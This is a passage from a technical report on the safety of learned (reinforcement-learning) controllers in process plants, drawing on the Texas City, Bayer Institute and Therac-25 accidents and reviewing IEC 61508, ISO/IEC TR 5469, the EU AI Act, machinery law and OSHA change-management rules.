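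When the operator finally opened the outlet, this sped up the overflow. Hot liquid leaving the bottom passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, which heated the upper part of the tower and made its contents expand. At about 13:14 liquid spilled into the pipe at the top. Its weight raised the pressure on three relief valves lower down, which opened for six minutes and discharged 196,500 litres into a drum. The drum overflowed through an open stack. The refinery had replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment in 1997 but had not connected the new equipment to a flare, which burns off vapour safely. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 people.

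The tower had no automatic shutdown on high level. The CSB notes that, even with working instruments, the refinery would have depended on operators acting correctly and in time. Where overfilling a tower could have severe consequences, it recommends duplicate instruments and a highly reliable SIS that operates independently of normal control. The accident also shows that such a system needs a sensor that still reads correctly when the tower is badly overfilled, since a second transmitter with the same short span and wrong density setting would have given the same false reading as the first.

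These lessons also apply to learned controllers. A level reading of 78% and falling would not have prompted a learned controller to stop the feed, and if it had reacted late, it might have made the same harmful correction as the operator. A shield or fallback controller could also make a harmful correction if engineers have tested its safe action only in normal operation.

Training on records from this tower would have added another problem, because the policy would have learned to break the written procedure. Operators had started up the tower 19 times in the previous five years, and most of those startups had deviated from the procedure. In the majority, operators heated the tower at more than twice the permitted rate of 28°C an hour. The operator on duty that day could not recall a startup with the level as low as 50%, the value in the procedure. Methods that keep a policy close to recorded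 actions, such as conservative Q-learning, would have made these deviations harder to correct.

Other causes would matter less with a policy in control, because a policy does not get tired or change shifts. Operators had probably become exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and the night shift passed on very little about what it had done. People would still need training to supervise the policy, and BP had already cut its central training staff from 28 to eight.

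New equipment alone did not prevent overfilling. In December 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during startup after a newly installed level transmitter failed, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

### Institute: starting up a new control system

Bayer's plant in Institute, West Virginia, made the insecticide methomyl. One vessel, the residue treater, destroyed leftover methomyl in hot solvent before the waste went to a boiler as fuel. At about 135°C the methomyl decomposed as fast as it arrived, so its concentration stayed below 0.5%. If the vessel was too cool, methomyl would build up and could then decompose all at once, releasing a lot of heat and gas. Operators therefore had to fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it before letting any methomyl in.

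Interlocks enforced this order. One kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough, another kept it shut if the pressure was too high, and a third required the solvent to be circulating. All were part of the DCS. Bypassing the temperature and pressure interlocks required a password that the control room operators did not have.

On 28 August 2008 Bayer was restarting the unit for the first time since replacing the vessel and the control system. Operators fed in methomyl before filling and heating the vessel. In a later summary, the CSB states that staff had bypassed safety interlocks, were inadequately trained, and were using an improperly configured control board. Equipment faults upstream had also left far more methomyl than usual in the feed. The reaction ran away, and the vessel exploded at about 22:35. The explosion killed two employees whom control room staff had sent to find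 out why the pressure was rising. Eight other people needed treatment for possible chemical exposure, and officials told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

The designers of the vessel's relief system had assumed that the methomyl concentration would never exceed 1%. The normal feed could contain up to about 22%, so the assumption held only if the procedure and the interlocks worked. Bypassing the interlocks left the relief system too small, so the two were not independent layers of protection. A reinforcement learning policy can create the same dependence if engineers size a relief valve for the conditions in which the policy normally keeps the plant.

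One barrier that did work that night was a blanket of steel rope, which needed no signal, password or operator. It surrounded a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The tank was about 20 metres from the explosion, and debris hit the blanket without damaging the tank.

Installing a learned controller also means new screens, new procedures and pressure to get the plant running. Bayer's operators had become proficient with a similar control system on a neighbouring unit, but this did not prepare them for the methomyl unit. The revised operating procedure was still unfinished on the night of the restart. A company should not assume that operators who have supervised a learned controller on one column can supervise one on another column. It should also test every interlock after installing the controller and prevent the controller from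 starting while any interlock is bypassed.

The comparison is limited because Bayer had replaced the whole control system, leaving operators no familiar one to return to. A company can usually add a learned controller while keeping the old controls in place, and have it only give advice at first, as ENEOS did for six months. A learned controller is therefore easier to introduce safely than a new control system, as long as the company does not introduce both during the same shutdown.

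### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The clearest case of a company relying on software after removing interlocks is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

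AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25, decided to monitor the machine by computer and not to duplicate all the existing hardware safety mechanisms and interlocks, as Leveson explains in *Safeware*. Parts of the software came from earlier models. One earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error that contributed to deaths in Tyler, Texas. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, which limited the harm the error could do. No one discovered the error in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents.

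A good safety record with interlocks in place therefore does not show that the software is safe without them. Suppose a policy has run the solvent vessel for four years without an accident, but a separate interlock has cut off the feed ten times because of the policy's mistakes. If the company removes the interlock because of the clean record, it can expect two or three overfills a year, which it could have predicted from the interlock's log.

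Repairing a fault is harder in a learned controller than in conventional software. A programmer can correct a known error and inspect the changed lines, but a neural network's wrong response has no single line to correct, and retraining to remove it may alter other responses that were right. However, preventing harm with a separate trip is easier on a tank than on a Therac-25, because a tank often takes minutes or hours to overfill, whereas a radiation machine can injure a patient before anyone has time to react.

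Three decades later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. This is true of most safety instrumented systems, whose logic solvers are computers. Their programs are usually short and rarely change, so they are much easier to check than a learned policy. But anyone who gains access to them can alter them. In 2017 attackers deployed malware against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Dark Reading's *US Treasury Sanctions Russian Institution Linked to Triton Malware* reports that the plant shut down automatically.

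Separate sensors and valves are not enough if the control system and the safety instrumented system (SIS) share a network. Sharing a network matters more when a learned controller adds connections to a supplier or a cloud service. Removing the policy's write access to the SIS stops a faulty policy from changing a trip, but an attacker will look for other ways in.

### Thirty-four control failures

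A single accident cannot show which kinds of mistake are common. The best-known attempt to count them is HSE's *Out of control* (2003), which analyses 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the share of incidents attributed to each primary cause. The last column, which is not from HSE, gives examples of what a similar mistake could look like with a learned controller.

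| Primary cause | Share of incidents | Possible equivalent with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | The reward ignores wear on the feed valve |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | A retrained policy goes into service without new tests |
| Design and implementation | 15% | The simulator leaves out the delay in a valve |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | The policy compensates for a drifting sensor that nobody recalibrates |
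| Installation and commissioning | 6% | Somebody enters a limit in the wrong units |

The percentages are rough because each incident accounts for about three percentage points and HSE chose the cases to raise awareness, not as a random sample. HSE has not changed the analysis since the first edition in 1995, but considers the lessons still valid. Leveson and Turner support the main finding. They write that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as omitted conditions, and describe the Therac-25 as unusual because coding errors played a part.

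Engineers can make the same kind of omission with reinforcement learning. They no longer write the control rule, but they still have to specify the reward, the limits and the range of conditions in the simulator. Reviewers of a conventional program can often see that the line for a condition is missing. An omission may be harder to find in a trained policy, because the policy produces an action for every input, including inputs that nobody considered.

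HSE's categories fit less well when a controller keeps changing. According to FMLink, about three-fifths of the failures were built in before operation began, which matches the combined share for specification and design. A conventional controller goes through those stages once, and again when somebody modifies it. The networks in the Trane trials retrained every day, so each day's version could contain a design fault that the previous one did not.

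## Standards, certification and law

Retraining a policy can introduce a new design fault into a plant overnight, but most of the rules that cover the plant were written for software that seldom changes. A buyer may also wrongly assume that a SIL certificate for the hardware covers the policy running on it.

### Who certifies what

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the general standard IEC 61508, states that IEC does not issue certificates itself. Independent bodies, such as Germany's TÜV companies, issue them.

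| What | Who judges it | What the judgement covers |
|---|---|---|
| A device, such as a transmitter or logic solver | Usually a certification body that the manufacturer pays | How the maker designed it and how often it should fail |
| An SIF | The plant's engineers, then an assessor from outside the design team | One protective action, from sensor to valve |
| A management process | A certification body or a customer's auditor | How a company specifies, tests and changes safety functions |
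| A whole plant | The operator, under a safety regulator | Control of major hazards, with no SIL for the plant |
| A learned controller outside the SIS | Nobody, under the functional safety standards | Nothing, unless the plant's own review covers it |

A device certificate can't establish the safety integrity level (SIL) of a whole safety instrumented function. Suppose a transmitter certified for use up to SIL 3 has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001, the logic solver 0.0001 and the single shutoff valve 0.012. The total is 0.0131, so the function reaches only SIL 1. The IEC draft likewise gives no final SIL for part of a safety function.

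The draft also lets manufacturers apply SILs to the hardware that runs any class of software, including neural networks that nobody knows how to verify. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that its policy runs on a "SIL 3" processor. The certificate would cover how reliably the processor computes, but the policy could still output a dangerous valve position.

IEC 61511 requires a functional safety assessment of the safety instrumented function (SIF) before hazardous material enters the plant. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team, who may work for the same company. Regulators look at the whole site. In the European Union, operators of the most hazardous sites must send the authorities a safety report. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does not approve plants in advance,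 but employers must certify at least every three years that they have checked their own compliance.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Manufacturers of safety devices mostly follow IEC 61508, from which the process industry's IEC 61511 derives. The 2010 second edition of Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software architecture techniques. The table makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

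"Not recommended" means that a developer who uses the technique has to justify it in the safety plan and agree it with the assessor. Engineers sometimes overstate this as a ban on AI above SIL 1. The line was also written for software that uses AI to respond to faults while running, not for a neural network that decides when to trip a reactor.

IEC 61508 is still a serious obstacle to using a neural network in a safety function. Developers following it write a specification, turn it into a design and code, and trace each requirement through to a test. A network's behaviour comes from its training data, so there is no line of code to trace to a requirement such as "close the valve at 90%". Two specialists at the German accident insurers' safety institute, writing in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, concluded that the standard held no usable information on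 the subject.

The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The software part is still in development, and its last vote closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

The new edition of IEC 61508 will mostly refer readers to other documents for AI. The 2025 draft of its software part only cites outside guidance on AI, which suggests that the old line on fault correction will be removed. The drafts also disagreed about which AI the standard covers. The general part covered conventional software, and some AI if developers also followed a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The software part, as reproduced in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, also covered a class of AI for which no accepted methods exist. Anyone planning a product around the new edition should wait for the published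 wording on which AI it covers.

### Three uses of AI in TR 5469

The most detailed official guidance so far is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

The second use is a learned controller with a separate SIS. TR 5469 says less about this than its scope suggests, because it concentrates on AI within safety systems or in their development. It does describe a conventional backup controller and a supervisor that keeps AI inside safe limits. It also warns that crude limits can restrict an AI controller so much that it just imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for installing the AI controller.

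TR 5469 then gives an example classification scheme with two scales. The Bureau of Indian Standards has made the text public in an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first scale, the usage level, describes how close the AI comes to the safety function. The plant examples below illustrate the scheme but are not part of it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Plant example | May it learn in service? |
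|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, able to decide automatically | A network that decides when to trip | No |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without deciding | A network that looks for faults in an SIS transmitter | No |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A program that drafts trip logic for engineers to check | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A policy that changes how often the vessel reaches its trip | No |
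| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A policy that plans deliveries and has no link to the vessel's controls | Yes |

The scheme's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A policy that controls how full the vessel is can change that rate, so it belongs at level C, though many engineers would expect a fully separate SIS to put it at level D. The scheme allows a level C policy to learn only during development, which would rule out the daily retraining in the Trane trials if those plants had an SIS whose demand rate the controller could change.

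A company could argue for level D without relying on the demand rate, because even with frequent demands, the accident rate cannot be much higher than the rate at which the SIF fails dangerously. If the company tolerates 0.0005 accidents a year, the SIF may fail dangerously at most 0.0005 times a year, or about 0.00000006 times an hour. That rate falls within SIL 3 for a function that works continuously. The company would also have to show that no fault in the policy can disable the SIF. Few companies would pay for this just to let a policy learn in service, because retraining it offline costs much less.

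The second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but known additional methods can cover what they lack. No known methods are sufficient for Class III. One product can contain several classes, since the low-level code that runs a neural network may be Class I while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

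According to TR 5469, a learned controller at level C needs a suitable set of extra requirements if its policy is Class II, but no such set is known for a Class III policy. A company that cannot explain how it verified its policy therefore has a problem under this scheme, even with a good safety instrumented system (SIS).

The German specialists objected to the draft scheme because its usage levels ignore the danger of the plant as a whole, so a policy on a warm-water tank and one on a chlorine reactor can both be at level C. They also found it odd to classify AI by its compliance with standards that don't address AI. The published version kept both features. The scheme is still useful for the question about demand rates, but it can't replace a risk analysis of the particular plant.

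### The requirements still being written

ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which has three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Rudy Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee for industrial control, listed all three as in progress in May 2026. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, also stressed that AI in manufacturing must meet the current safety standards in the meantime. According to ISO/IEC, a committee comment period on the examples ended in April, which put that part at a fairly early stage.

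DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the first part, lists the same three uses as TR 5469 and says the document will work alongside existing functional safety standards. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out before that document, it may refer developers to requirements that are not yet published.

Myklebust and colleagues note that leadership of the standards committees has passed from consultants to large companies, with people from Siemens and the chip maker NVIDIA leading the work on IEC 61508 and someone from NVIDIA leading TR 5469. These companies have the expertise, but they also sell products for safety systems, so plant operators have a reason to comment on the drafts.

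### Should AI be allowed inside a safety function?

One argument for keeping AI out of safety trips is that a trip's task is simple. The rule "close the valve at 90%" fits on one line, and a technician can test it completely. A neural network would add ways to fail without improving the rule. Belliardi adds that with machine learning, an incident may not be reproducible and an audit may be impossible. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe.

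Some dangers, however, have no simple threshold. Suppose the first sign of a runaway reaction is a pattern across 20 temperatures, none of them near its own limit. A conventional trip acts only when one temperature is high, by which time cooling may no longer be enough. If a trained network recognises the pattern ten minutes earlier, a rule against AI removes the only protection that could have acted in time. TR 5469 likewise describes the value of AI in safety functions as its potential to provide new ways to reduce risk.

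Niclas Flehmig and co-workers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) propose conditions for allowing an AI that is retrained after deployment. They start from a design in TR 5469, in which limiting logic keeps the AI's output within a permitted range and a supervisor can switch to a simple conventional backup. They add a separate monitor that calculates an index of how far the AI has degraded. A human supervisor uses the index to decide when the AI needs an update. Another component then retrains the AI offline, and the new version must pass verification before it replaces the old one.

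This design suits an AI that controls a process better than one that decides when to trip it. A controller's dangerous output is often visibly wrong, such as a valve 100% open when the level is high. But a trip function fails dangerously by outputting "no trip", which is also the correct output nearly all the time. If the network misses a runaway reaction, neither the limiting logic nor the human supervisor can detect the error unless it can recognise the reaction by other means. The supervisor can notice slow degradation over months but has no time to catch one missed trip.

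Keeping a conventional high-temperature trip that can act on its own solves part of the problem, because the plant is then no worse off than before if the network misses a pattern. Engineers should calculate the risk as if the network did not exist. This arrangement fits level C of TR 5469, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable.

Today, the case for keeping AI out of functions that carry a safety integrity level (SIL) is stronger than the case for allowing it, because the requirements for allowing it are unfinished and Myklebust and colleagues themselves expect to need it only rarely. That could change for hazards that conventional instruments detect too late, once developers can measure how often a network misses a real event. Measuring this will require many more examples of such events than most plants have recorded.

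### When the EU AI Act treats a controller as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and a system can fall into that category by being a safety component. The Act's 2024 text defines this as a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. It gives water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as examples.

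In a district heating boiler, a neural network that shuts off the burner at high pressure performs a safety function, so it is high-risk. A policy that adjusts the burner to save fuel, with a separate conventional trip for high pressure, has a good claim to be outside the category, because its job is to run the boiler and the trip protects people if the policy fails. Without the trip, a control error by the same policy could burst the boiler and endanger people, and the company would find it very hard to argue that the policy was not a safety component.

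A separate safety instrumented system (SIS) can change a controller's legal classification even if the controller's code stays the same. To qualify for the exemption, the company has to show that the SIS protects against the controller's failures, which would be hard if the safety trip relied on the same pressure transmitter as the controller. For AI in regulated products, the law firm Paul, Weiss warns that realistic failure modes can lead to high-risk classification regardless of the supplier's stated purpose for the product.

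The company's documents also have to be consistent. If the company credits an AI-based shield with a tenfold risk reduction in its LOPA, it is treating the shield as performing a safety function, so it can't tell a market regulator that the shield is only an efficiency feature.

The EU AI Act's list of critical infrastructure does not include chemical manufacture, so a learned controller on a butadiene column would not be high-risk on that basis. A gas-treatment plant is harder to classify because the list includes the supply of gas. AI can also be high-risk under product law if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs third-party assessment.

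The Digital Omnibus, which changed the dates for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cooley adds that the law also clarifies the Act's scope, so companies should check the amended definitions and not rely on summaries written before July 2026.

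Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and test for accuracy and robustness. For critical infrastructure, they can normally assess their own compliance without an outside body. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification. This allows planned retraining, but a general statement that the policy will improve over time would probably not be enough. The provider would have to state what may change, within what limits, and which tests every new version must pass.

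### Compressors, chillers and other machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers many items inside a process plant, such as compressors and packaged chillers, but not a distillation column as such. The products under its strictest rules include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in. The manufacturer must involve an independent assessor, called a notified body, in approving these products.

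The list applies only where machine learning performs a safety function. It therefore does not cover a compressor with a learned speed controller and a conventional overspeed trip, provided the trip does not depend on the controller. A policy that nobody changes after training may not count as "self-evolving", but the wording is open to interpretation, so keeping the policy out of the safety function is a more dependable way to stay off the list.

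Some duties apply even when the learned controller is outside the safety function. Machinery whose control logic evolves must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. An owner who later adds a learned controller can also take on a manufacturer's duties if the addition was not in the original plan and creates new risks that require further protection. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) treats machinery as a special case in the amended AI Act, so a supplier needs to read the Act together with machinery law.

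### Daily retraining under US process safety rules

The United States has no similar legal class for AI in process plants. OSHA's 1992 process safety rule applies to sites that hold more than set amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of a flammable gas in one place. That rule and one from the Environmental Protection Agency have nearly identical requirements on managing changes. An office chiller plant like those in the Trane trials would usually be outside both rules, but a butadiene column would almost certainly be covered.

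The rule requires written procedures for any change to process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Before making a change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train affected workers before the changed process starts up.

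Suppose a company retrains a policy on such a column every night. Each morning the column and the valves are the same, but the rule that moves the valves is different, which looks like a change in technology. At four staff hours per review, the company would spend 1,460 hours a year, and four hours is too short to examine a new network properly.

The company could argue that each new version of the policy is a replacement in kind. This might work for a narrow update if the design specification stated the policy's inputs, its permitted outputs, the largest allowed difference from the previous version, and the tests that every version must pass. A version that met these requirements would satisfy the specification, as a new pump of the same rating does. But unlike two such pumps, two networks can pass the same tests and respond differently to a feed that no test included. The argument is weakest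 for the rare conditions that process safety is concerned with, so a cautious company would not rely on it for nightly updates.

A better arrangement is to collect data every day but release a new policy only a few times a year. Engineers train each candidate offline, repeat all the earlier tests, run it in shadow mode, and put it through a full change review. They keep the previous version ready to reload. The controller loses some efficiency between releases, but this matters little on a column whose equipment fouls over months. The arrangement also satisfies the level C restriction in TR 5469.

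A separate safety instrumented system (SIS) helps the learned controller's legal position less in the United States than in Europe. OSHA's maintenance requirements cover controls, sensors, alarms and interlocks alike, and its rule on managing changes does not exempt ordinary control systems. A separate SIS does help in reviewing how a change affects safety and health, because the reviewer can show what will stop the process if the new version of the controller is wrong. OSHA also requires equipment to follow recognised good engineering practice and has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example, so a voluntary standard can matter a great deal in an inspection.

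### Government advice on AI in operational technology

In December 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in several countries published non-binding guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safes. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions in plants.

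The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving outside systems lasting access to it. An advisory policy can work this way if an operator types in its recommendations, but a cloud-based policy in closed loop cannot, because its commands have to enter the network. The plant then needs either to restrict that path to a few named setpoints and check each value locally, as Google's data centres do, or to run the policy on site and let only data leave.

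Belliardi considers security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing more urgent than safety standards, and further behind. This priority is reasonable for plants with a separate safety instrumented system (SIS), because the SIS already limits the harm from a reinforcement learning policy's mistakes, but attackers can target the SIS itself.

### The evidence file

No standard yet prescribes the full set of safety documents for a learned controller outside the safety instrumented system (SIS). IEC's draft suggests a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in its intended setting. The IET guidance groups the evidence for AI under ten headings, from hazard analysis and data to human factors and maintenance. For a learned controller with a separate SIS, an assessor could reasonably ask for the following.

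| Document | What it should contain | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of role | Every value the policy can write, and its usage level and technology class with reasons | "The AI is not safety-related" |
| Map of shared parts | Sensors, valves, power, networks, workstations and staff common to the policy and the SIS | A diagram that shows only the logic solvers |
| Risk analysis | The policy's wrong actions as starting events, and the assumed demand rate for each SIF | The same figures as before the policy arrived |
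| Operating limits | Each limit, the equipment that enforces it, and a test with out-of-range commands | Limits that exist only in the reward |
| Training record | Data, simulator version, reward, and the conditions left out | A single average score |
| Test results | Frozen sensors, stuck valves, unusual feeds and startups, including the failed runs | Tests on normal days only |
| Change record | Every released version, its approval and the tests it repeated | A supplier who updates the policy remotely without notice |
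| Fallback record | Handovers from disturbed conditions, and operators' practice in manual control | One handover on a calm afternoon |
| Service record | Demands, trips, blocked commands and takeovers, compared with the assumptions | Energy savings and uptime |
| Security record | Who can reach the policy and the SIS, and by what path | One password for both |
| Legal classification | The reasons for the policy's class under each law that applies | A conclusion that contradicts the risk analysis |

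Myklebust and colleagues include "defeaters" among the new topics for AI safety cases. A defeater is a fact that would make part of the argument fail. For the vessel, one example would be that both level transmitters misread foam. Engineers should record such facts and how they would detect them, because an assessor has nothing to test in a file that contains only favourable evidence.

The file also has to describe the policy that is running. Engineers can calculate a fingerprint of the approved policy, a short code that changes if any part of the network changes, and record it in the file. The assessor can then ask an operator to display the running policy's fingerprint, and compare it with the recorded one. If the controller were retrained every night, the two fingerprints would differ by the next morning.
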